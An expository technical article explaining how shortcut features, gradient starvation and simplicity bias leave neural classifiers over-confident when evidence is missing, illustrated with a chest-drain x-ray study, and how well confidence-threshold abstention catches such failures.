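# Why over-confident classifiers fail when the features they rely on are missing, and whether abstention catches it

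## Classifiers, confidence and the option to abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and with each label they output a number that people read as confidence. Training doesn't make a network use all the evidence for a label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes an audit of a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest x-rays. The model did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for these patients because they are untreated.

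One safeguard is abstention, which means the system declines to give a label when its confidence is too low. This helps only if confidence drops when evidence is missing.

Here, a feature is any pattern in the input that a classifier can use, like the edge of a collapsed lung or the fur of an animal. The drain is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label true. A missing-feature input lacks some or all of the features that the model uses to predict its label. Partial evidence is whatever part of the usual evidence the input still contains.

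### From raw scores to probabilities

For each of its $K$ labels the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability. For any input, the probabilities sum to one over the labels the classifier was trained on.

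Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.07 when the correct label gets a probability of 0.936, 0.69 when it gets 0.5, and 4.6 when it gets 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies among inputs it cannot tell apart. If 80% of such a group carry label A and the network gives A the probability $q$ on all of them, its average loss is $-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$.

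Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers a calibrated classifier gives at confidence 0.8, 80% are correct. Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A model that ignores the x-ray and reports the overall rate of collapsed lungs for every patient is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of inputs. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training calibrates a model to the prevalence of disease in each group, with a drain and without. They tested a classifier built on a recent medical image model using x-rays in which the presence of a drain was no longer related to whether the lung had collapsed. The classifier was over-confident when a drain was visible and under-confident when there was none.

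The size of the effect is easy to work out. To move a risk score $r$ from a group with prevalence $\pi_g$ to a common prevalence $\pi^*$, Kina and Petersen use a standard correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. The odds of the corrected score $r'$ are the old odds times the ratio between the odds of the two prevalences:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

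Suppose that in the training data, three in four x-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with one in four without. If both groups are corrected to a prevalence of one half, a score of 0.9 with a drain becomes 0.75, and so does a score of 0.5 without one. The lung provides the same amount of evidence in both cases, so the difference between the original scores comes from the drain.

### A classifier that may decline

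The standard formal treatment comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, in which $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ is a selection function that decides whether the system gives out $f$'s label. In the simple version $g(x)$ is 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention. Two numbers describe how the pair behaves. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers:

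$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

Selective risk is the average loss on those answers alone. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, it is simply their error rate:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}$$

Suppose a classifier would get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. With the option to abstain, it declines 200 inputs and gets 40 of the other 800 wrong. Its coverage is 0.8, and its selective risk is 40/800, or 5%, down from 10%. The 200 abstentions prevented 60 errors but also withheld 140 answers that would have been right. Some of those 140 would have been lucky guesses. The rest are false abstentions, in which the system declined an input despite sufficient evidence. Selective risk does not measure false abstentions, so it should always be reported with coverage.

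In practice, $g$ is nearly always a threshold on a confidence score. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in their survey *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, describe softmax confidence as a widely used choice. To get 80% coverage, one can run the classifier on held-out data and set the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores. The classifier will then accept about 80% of inputs like the held-out ones, but if a hospital's new scanner crops every image, it may accept a much larger or smaller share at the same threshold.

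### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold go if abstentions and errors have known costs? Chow answered this in papers of 1957 and 1970. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer nothing and an abstention $c$. Write $p_{\max}(x)$ for the true probability of the most likely label given the input $x$. Giving that label is wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, which is therefore its expected cost. Abstaining costs $c$ for certain. So the system should abstain when

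$$1 - p_{\max}(x) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_{\max}(x) < 1 - c.$$

For $c = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.9. If the best label has a 95% chance of being right, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for abstaining. At 80% the expected loss of answering is 0.2, twice that of abstaining, so the system should abstain. At exactly 90% the two are equal. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) follows most of the literature in taking $c$ below 0.5, so the system never gives a label that has less than an even chance of being right.

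Different errors rarely do equal harm, so the general rule is to abstain when every label has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose a missed collapsed lung has a loss of 20, a false alarm 1 and an abstention 0.5, and the true probability of collapse is 4%. Reporting "no collapse" has an expected loss of 0.8 and reporting "collapse" has one of 0.96, so the system should abstain even though there is a 96% chance that the lung is fine.

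A hospital may not be able to assign a numerical penalty to an abstention. It might instead set a maximum error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations lead to the same strategy as the one with explicit penalties. That strategy is to use the best available classifier and accept inputs whose expected loss is below a cut-off, deciding ties at random where needed. The formulations differ only in how the cut-off is found.

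Chow's rule assumes that $p_{\max}(x)$ is a true probability, meaning how often the best label is right for inputs like $x$ where the system is in use. A softmax output is a network's estimate of that probability, based on the features the network uses and the mix of cases it trained on. If the softmax confidence is 0.95 but the true probability is 0.7, this error leads a system with $c = 0.1$ to answer, with an expected loss of 0.3, when abstaining would have meant a loss of 0.1.

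Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of the probabilities impossible in practice. But Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule depends only on whether the top probability is above or below $1 - c$. With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8, so the decision is unaffected if a true probability of 0.88 is estimated as 0.96, but changes if a true probability of 0.6 is estimated as 0.96.

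Calibration can partly bring a classifier's confidence into line with its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a common method described in Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), divides every logit by one number $T$, chosen on held-out data, before applying the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.74 instead of 0.94, and the label stays the same. This can bring a fixed threshold such as 0.9 closer to its intended meaning. It does little for the trade-off between coverage and risk, which depends on how the scores rank the inputs.

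Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this precise by comparing a selective classifier with a perfect ordering, one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For a classifier that is 90% accurate, a perfect ordering makes no errors up to a coverage of 90%, and at 95% coverage it is still right on 94.7% of its answers. They bound the shortfall of a real system by five terms:

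- noise in the labels themselves, which no model could predict from the input
- a model too limited to learn the right decision
- a score that puts inputs in the wrong order
- the randomness of small samples
- a remainder for imperfect training and for changes in the data after deployment

Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not change the ordering term. To improve that term, a system needs a score based on different information.

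### Three ways for evidence to run short

How a system ought to respond to missing evidence depends on what is left, and there are three situations to keep apart.

Sometimes the feature that a model relies on most is absent, but the label is still true and other evidence for it is visible. This is a *missing preferred feature*. An untreated collapsed lung is an example, because the image shows the lung but no drain. A good system gives the label, with as much confidence as the remaining evidence supports. Abstaining here is a false abstention. It may still be the best that a poor model can do, because a radiologist who receives the case will look at the lung, whereas a confident "no collapse" could send the patient home. But the fault then lies in the classifier, and a hospital that sees many such abstentions should want a better one. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure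 Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a wider family of changes that alter the input but preserve the label. In its hypothetical example, a classifier that tells apes from bears is given an image of a kind of ape that was not in its training data, and the right answer is still "ape".

An *unsettled label* is one where the remaining features are compatible with more than one answer. For example, an x-ray may be cropped so that the part of the lung where a collapse would show is outside the frame. If 60% of patients with such an image have a collapsed lung, a good system reports a probability of about 0.6. Whether it then answers depends on $c$. It abstains at $c = 0.1$ and answers at $c = 0.45$, where the threshold is 0.55. Ruggieri and Pugnana call this kind of abstention ambiguity rejection and connect it with randomness that no amount of training data removes. This is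 only partly true when features are missing, because more training will not reveal what is outside the frame, but a second x-ray will. Abstention is therefore most useful when it leads somebody to take that second x-ray.

In the *lone correlate* case, a feature that usually accompanies a label is present, but nothing that belongs to any known label is. For example, a classifier of wolves and dogs that has learned to associate wolves with snow might receive a photograph of an empty snowfield. Neither label is true, so any answer would be wrong, and under Chow's rule the classifier should abstain at any $c$ below 1. It should report that it sees none of its classes, rather than that it can't decide between them. Softmax can't express this, because the probabilities of "wolf" and "dog" must sum to one. The usual remedy is what Ruggieri and Pugnana call novelty rejection, which declines inputs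 that lie far from the training data. It may miss the snowfield, because the training data was full of snow. A drain in a chest whose lung has already re-expanded is not a lone correlate, because "no collapse" is then a correct label, and a good system gives it.

### Measuring how well a score separates inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as the snowfield, comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers mostly report two numbers to measure how well a score separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones.

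AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random input of one kind above a random input of the other. A score that separates the two kinds perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has 0.5. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so a lower value is better.

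Suppose 20 in-distribution inputs receive confidence scores of 0.90 (eighteen inputs), 0.60 (one) and 0.30 (one), and five OOD inputs score 0.95, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Each input at 0.90 outranks four of the OOD inputs, which gives 72 pairs. The input at 0.60 outranks three and the one at 0.30 outranks one, so the in-distribution input ranks higher in 76 of the 100 pairs and AUROC is 0.76. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.95 and 0.70, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%.

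If the single score of 0.60 drops to 0.35, AUROC falls only from 0.76 to 0.74, but FPR95 doubles to 80% because the threshold also has to drop to 0.35, which admits two more OOD inputs. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the few ordinary inputs with the lowest scores, which may well include those with missing features.

AUROC also measures how well a model diagnoses. The collapsed-lung model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited had an AUROC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Kina and Petersen tested a conventionally trained network on x-rays of healthy lungs with a drain and collapsed lungs without one. They measured an AUROC of 0.23, and a value below 0.5 means that the healthy lung usually got the higher score. Recalibrating separately for x-rays with and without a drain raised the figure to 0.73, because two different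 corrections, unlike a single one, can change the order of the scores. However, on x-rays where the collapsed lungs had a drain and the healthy ones didn't, recalibration lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73. It also requires someone to tell the system whether a drain is present.

An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two kinds of input it compares. Jaeger and colleagues object that work on OOD detection usually tests whether a method separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, although the stated purpose is to catch wrong answers. A method can then score worse for accepting an unfamiliar input, such as an ape, that the classifier labelled correctly. Comparing right answers with wrong ones fixes this, but a method that alters the classifier also changes which answers are wrong, so it can score better by adding errors that are easy to spot. Jaeger and colleagues recommend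 averaging the selective risk over all thresholds, which counts both the errors a method causes and those it fails to catch.

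## How training leaves a classifier dependent on part of the evidence

A chest x-ray of a patient treated for a collapsed lung shows both the collapse and the drain. A large network can learn both features, but training does not require it to. An example changes the network less as the network's error on it shrinks, and one good feature can remove most of that error before the network has learned the others.

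### Gradient starvation

Training changes the weights in small steps along the negative gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution to a step is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label.

Take a classifier with two labels, A and B, and two features. Feature 1 has the value +1 in every A and −1 in every B. Feature 2 has the values +0.3 and −0.3. Either feature identifies the label perfectly. The classifier gives A the logit $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and B the logit 0, and both weights start at zero. With a step size of $\eta$, an example of A changes each weight by

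$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(1-p)\,x_i$$

and examples of B have the same effect. The second weight grows 0.3 times as fast as the first, and the feature it multiplies is also 0.3 times as large, so feature 2 adds only 0.09 to the logit for every 1 that feature 1 adds. When $p$ reaches 0.99 on the training examples, their logit is 4.6, of which feature 2 supplies 0.38. An input with only feature 1 then gets a confidence of 0.985, and an input with only feature 2 gets 0.59.

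By this point $1-p$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.01, so each step is a fiftieth of its original size. Getting $p$ to 0.9999 would take nearly a hundred times as many steps as getting it to 0.99, and would raise the confidence on feature 2 alone only to 0.68. If feature 1 had never been in the data, the confidence on feature 2 would have reached 0.99.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect and worked out a case in which the features differ in frequency. Every example of a class contains feature 1, a share $\lambda$ of them also contains feature 2, and neither feature occurs in the other class. If training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$, then its confidence on an input with only feature 2 is at most

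$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and training up to 99.99%, the bound is 72%, even though feature 2 is conclusive evidence for the class. The proof covers a small network whose first layer already separates the classes before training and that starts with a larger weight on the common feature. In this setting, the network is unsure when only the rare feature is present, so a threshold of 0.9 would lead to a false abstention rather than a confident error.

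The same paper tested the idea by training a standard network on photographs of cats and dogs, with every dog picture brightened and every cat picture darkened. The network classified new pictures altered in the same way with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 43.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The paper attributes this failure to the frequency of the brightness cue, but brightness is also a very simple feature, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

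*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition. It assigns each feature a strength $s_i$ in the training data, and measures the network's response $z_j^*$ to each feature at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if a stronger $i$ means a weaker response to $j$:

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that the stronger of two features limits how much the network learns from the weaker one when there are two labels, the features are slightly coupled across the training examples, and the network is wide enough for a linear approximation to describe its training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not explicitly show gradients shrinking as training goes on.

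A very small change in the training data can make a classifier depend on only part of the evidence. In the paper's simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two groups of points in a plane with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow straight gap between the groups, and the network trained on the shifted points used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

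In its experiment with coloured digits, a network learns to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the two sets of training data, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training led to 23.7% test accuracy, against 73% for a network trained on grey images. This gap is weak evidence of starvation, because shape predicts the training labels at most 75% of the time, so even a classifier that combined the two cues perfectly would follow colour whenever they disagreed. The network's confidence is stronger evidence. On blank images that kept only the colour, a classifier calibrated to the training data would be 80% to 90% sure, but the network was almost completely certain, with an entropy of 0.00.

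A network trained to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% of the time on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. Starvation does no harm when the strong feature is as reliable in use as it was in training, and the paper suggests it may even keep a network from overfitting to weaker cues.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find solutions that use the simplest feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the boundary a classifier needs to use it. If all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other, the classifier needs only one cut. If the two kinds alternate in five slabs along a line, it needs four.

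Shah and colleagues built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which destroys its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features at once changed neither its decisions nor its logits, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the simple feature was removed from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and data to do so.

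The same pattern appeared with images. Each input showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another test, the simple feature was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the noisy feature and reached only about 95%.

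Shah and colleagues also proved that the effect occurs in a network with one hidden layer that can use either a one-cut or a two-cut feature. The proof uses the hinge loss, which gives no further correction once an example's score passes a fixed margin, so simplicity bias is not limited to cross-entropy. All of this evidence comes from datasets designed to contain features that differ sharply in simplicity. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that real data behaves the same way.

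If this bias makes a network ignore the photograph, its confidence is just as high when the photograph contradicts the digit. Shah and colleagues note that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs from logits or softmax probabilities may fail for this reason.

### The optimiser and the amount of data

More recent work makes the bias look less inevitable, because it depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The worked example above uses plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common alternative, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients still moves. If both weights in the example grew at the same speed, the confidence on feature 2 alone would be 0.74 instead of 0.59 by the time confidence on the training examples reached 0.99.

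*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a small network trained on clusters of synthetic data, gradient descent uses one of two informative dimensions, whereas a simplified Adam uses both. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual small-batch version of gradient descent, across six datasets with shortcut features. In the point experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, however, switching to Adam made no difference.

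Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that neither SGD nor Muon, a newer optimiser, is better in general. They used each to train classifiers on handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position gave away the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. Classifiers trained with SGD learn features one after another, strongest first. Muon takes a step of the same size in every direction of a weight matrix, and classifiers trained with it learn features together. When the pixel was faint, SGD gave higher accuracy because the classifier learned the digit first. When the pixel was bright, the classifier trained with SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon gave higher accuracy.

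The number of training examples matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A candidate model $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of a description of the model, $N$ the number of examples and $D(p)$ the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on the true feature takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 20,000 examples, and the true feature is cheaper after that. Still more data can make an even more complex rule worthwhile, such as one that recognises which hospital an image came from, and this rule may fail at a new hospital. In tests on coloured digits with added watermarks,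 networks changed features in the order the theory predicts.

Training may not be the only cause. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that untrained networks with random weights already favour simple functions.

### The multi-view model

A network can learn to use only part of the evidence even when no feature is simpler or more common than another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) showed this in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, using what they call multi-view data, in which each class has several features that are each enough to identify it. For example, wheels, headlights or windows can each identify a car, but a photograph taken from the front may hide the wheels.

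Their illustration has two classes. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ belong to class 2. In 80% of the examples, both features of the correct class are present at strength 1. Another 10% contain only the first feature, and the last 10% contain only the second. Every example also contains one feature of the wrong class at strength 0.1, much as a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

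The random starting weights favour one feature of each class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$, and the network learns these first. They are enough to classify all the two-feature examples and half of the single-feature ones, 90% in total. Once the network classifies these examples correctly by a wide margin, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. They include eight of every nine class 1 training examples that contain $v_2$, because those eight also contain $v_1$. The rest are too few for the network to learn $v_2$, so it memorises them from incidental noise in each image. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new inputs.

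Memorised noise doesn't help classify a new image. The table shows the class 1 and class 2 scores for three new inputs, all from class 1 and containing a trace of $v_3$. The scores count each learned feature at its strength in the input and leave out noise.

| Class 1 features in the input | Network with $v_1$ and $v_3$ | Network with $v_2$ and $v_4$ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ and $v_2$ | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.05 |
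| only $v_1$ | 1 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.05 |
| only $v_2$ | 0 and 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.05 |

The first network puts the $v_2$ input in class 2 because the trace of $v_3$ is the only part of that input it has learned to recognize. The second network has learned none of the features in the $v_1$ input, so noise determines its output. Averaging the two networks' outputs gives the right class every time, because a full feature that one network has learned outweighs a trace that the other responds to. Two networks may learn the same feature, but if each of ten networks is equally likely to learn $v_1$ or $v_2$, the chance that none of them learns $v_2$ is 1 in 1,024.

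The theorem behind the illustration concerns a two-layer convolutional network that starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on cross-entropy. It assumes

- a very large number of classes, $k$
- two features per class, all of them orthogonal to one another and each confined to a few patches of the image
- correct labels
- a small share $\mu$ of single-feature examples.

With high probability, the network then fits all its training data but misclassifies a fraction between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ of new inputs, about half of the single-feature ones. The average of enough independently trained networks misclassifies at most $0.001\mu$.

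The result is limited by how large $k$ has to be. In the main text's example settings, the "missing" feature is still present at a strength of about $k^{-0.01}$. That is 0.93 for 1,000 classes, so the feature is hardly missing, and the strength falls to 0.1 only at $10^{100}$ classes. The full theorem allows other settings, but it proves only that the mechanism can occur and does not predict what any real network will do. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, proved the one-feature result again for the same architecture and showed that randomly removing features during training leads the network to learn both features.

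The evidence from real images is indirect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten copies of an image network from different random starts, and heatmaps showed the copies responding to different parts of the same cars. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one type of network was 76.4% accurate alone, and averaging the outputs of ten raised accuracy to 81.1%. Training the ten together as one large model gave only 73.2%. This fits the theory, because in joint training a feature that one member has learned lowers the loss for all of them. In another test, they gave new networks only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained one. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.8% for single networks but only from 80.3% to 78.8% for averages, so much of the information must exist in more than one place. On synthetic data without multiple views, averaging brought no consistent gain.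 These tests make a good case that different networks use different evidence, but they give weaker support to the claim that each network learns just one feature per class, since none of them removes a known feature to see whether the network fails.

Averaging helps in this model because chance decides which feature each network learns. When one feature is much simpler than the rest, every network learns that one. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles trained on their datasets still ignored all the complex features. Averaging ten x-ray models that all depend on the drain would probably produce a model that still depends on it.

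In *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) extend the multi-view model to OOD inputs, which they assume contain only traces of known features. A detector can then abstain by rejecting any input whose largest logit is low. For an idealised single network, they show that this wrongly rejects at most about half of the single-feature inputs, because the network never learned the one feature those inputs have. In the 80/20 illustration, this would be up to 10% of all ordinary inputs.

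### Collapsed lungs without a drain

The chest-drain study shows what such dependence can look like in medicine. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited an existing network for a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. Since 80% of the positive cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easier group. Positive predictions were right 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without.

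Doctors insert a drain only after they have found the collapsed lung, so when a drain is visible, the model's detection adds nothing to what they know. The untreated cases matter most because these patients may have no diagnosis yet. A hospital that judged the model by its overall AUROC would overestimate how well it works for them.

The comparison doesn't prove that the drain caused the whole gap. Untreated collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. In the same study, a hip fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, with no shortcut involved. Kina and Petersen's test is more direct evidence that a network can depend on the drain, although it concerned a different model. In that test, healthy lungs with a drain usually scored higher than collapsed lungs without one.

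Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients, but did not test abstention. Very different confidence scores can produce the same AUROC of 0.77. If most untreated patients scored near 0.45 and most healthy ones near 0.35, a system that required 90% confidence would abstain on nearly all of them, and a radiologist would look at the images. If the scores were near 0.02 and 0.01 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the system would report "no collapse" for most untreated patients with about 98% confidence.

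## Why softmax confidence can stay high when evidence is missing

An abstention threshold catches a missing feature only if losing that feature lowers the classifier's confidence below the threshold. Whether it does depends on how large the logits are and on what value the classifier receives in place of the feature. We can work through this by hand for a classifier with two labels and two features.

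### Losing half of a large logit

Let each feature have the value +1 in an A, −1 in a B, and 0 when it is missing. As in the example of gradient starvation, A gets the logit $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and B gets 0. With two labels, softmax reduces to the logistic function:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If both weights are 6, an A with both features has a logit of 12 and a confidence of 99.9994%. Without one of the features, the logit drops to 6, but the confidence is still 99.75%. The confidence falls to 50% only when both features are missing.

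The odds of A against B are $e^z$, so halving the logit takes the square root of the odds. Here they go from about 163,000 to 1 down to 403 to 1. When the logit is large, the error probability $\varepsilon$ implied by the confidence is almost exactly the inverse of the odds, which leads to a simple rule:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}} \approx e^{-z}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{half}} \approx e^{-z/2} \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

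In the example, halving the evidence raises $\varepsilon$ four-hundredfold, from 0.000006 to 0.0025, but the input still easily passes a confidence threshold of 90%. Losing half the logit brings confidence below that threshold only if confidence on the full evidence was below 98.8%. If ten equally weighted features made up the logit of 12, an input with two of them would still get 92% confidence.

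A confidence of 99.75% based on one feature is correct if the two labels are equally common and the feature agrees with the label 99.75% of the time. But if the remaining feature is a shortcut that is right only 70% of the time in deployment, the confidence should be 70%. On 10,000 such inputs, the classifier's confidence implies about 25 errors, but it makes 3,000. Under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1, the system should abstain whenever the probability of being right is below 90%, so it should decline all of these inputs. It answers all of them because its confidence is above that threshold.

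### When absence counts as evidence

In this coding, 0 is neutral, halfway between A and B, but many features have no neutral value. For example, a unit that detects chest drains has a high output when a drain is visible and an output near zero both when there is no drain and when the drain is outside the frame.

So now let each feature be 1 when present and 0 otherwise. An A has both features and a B has neither. The classifier also needs a bias, a constant that it adds to the logit for every input, so that it can choose B when it finds nothing:

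$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - 6$$

The table compares two choices of weights.

| Features present | Weights 6 and 6 | Weights 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both | A, 99.75% | A, 99.75% |
| only feature 1 | 50% | A, 98.2% |
| only feature 2 | 50% | B, 98.2% |
| neither | B, 99.75% | B, 99.75% |

With equal weights, an input with only one of the two features gets a logit of 0, so the classifier abstains at any confidence threshold above 50%. Weights of 10 and 2 work just as well on complete inputs, but the classifier then confidently gives opposite labels to the two kinds of incomplete input. If the weights add up to 12, a 90% threshold makes it abstain on these inputs only when the first weight is between about 3.8 and 8.2. Training often produces weights more uneven than that, for the reasons in the previous section.

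If feature 1 is the drain and feature 2 is the edge of the collapsed lung, the third row of the table represents an untreated patient. The classifier assigns 98.2% confidence to "no collapse" even though the collapse is visible. Because "no collapse" is defined by absence, a missing feature counts as evidence for it. The classifier cannot distinguish an absent drain from one it fails to detect.

Larger networks can build the same arrangement internally. *What is Missing?* (2026) proves by construction that a network can contain a unit that responds to the absence of a concept. The unit needs negative weights from the units that detect the concept, and positive input to activate it when those units are inactive. The evidence for B in the example, $6 - 10x_1 - 2x_2$, has this form. The proof does not show how much any given classifier depends on such units.

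A text model has the same problem when a document is too long for its input window. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) compared requests whose evidence had been cut off entirely with those whose evidence was inside the window. The model's average probability for its top option was 0.57 in both groups, and using that probability to tell them apart gave an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. Another version of the model averaged 0.82 with the evidence cut and 0.87 with it present, for an AUROC of 0.55. The model computes its probabilities from the shortened document, and nothing in that document marks it as incomplete.

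### Why training makes logits large

Cross-entropy training keeps increasing the logits, which makes the square-root rule matter more. For an example with a logit of $z$ in favour of its label, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.018 at a logit of 4, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.000006 at 12. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights lowers the loss further, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

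Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. Their theorem concerns linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier can label without error. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 in favour of its label. The remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore settles down while their length grows forever, though ever more slowly.

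In the first coding, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is (½, ½). Apart from a constant, the logit is $\log t$ when both features are present and $\tfrac{1}{2}\log t$ when only one is. Training for ten times as many steps divides the implied error probability by ten on complete inputs and by about 3.2 on inputs with a single feature. No single-feature inputs appear in training, so the classifier becomes more certain about them without learning anything about them, and the shortcut is still right only 70% of the time in use.

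Soudry and colleagues observed the same growth in a convolutional network trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the length of the last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the average loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident in the mistakes it still made.

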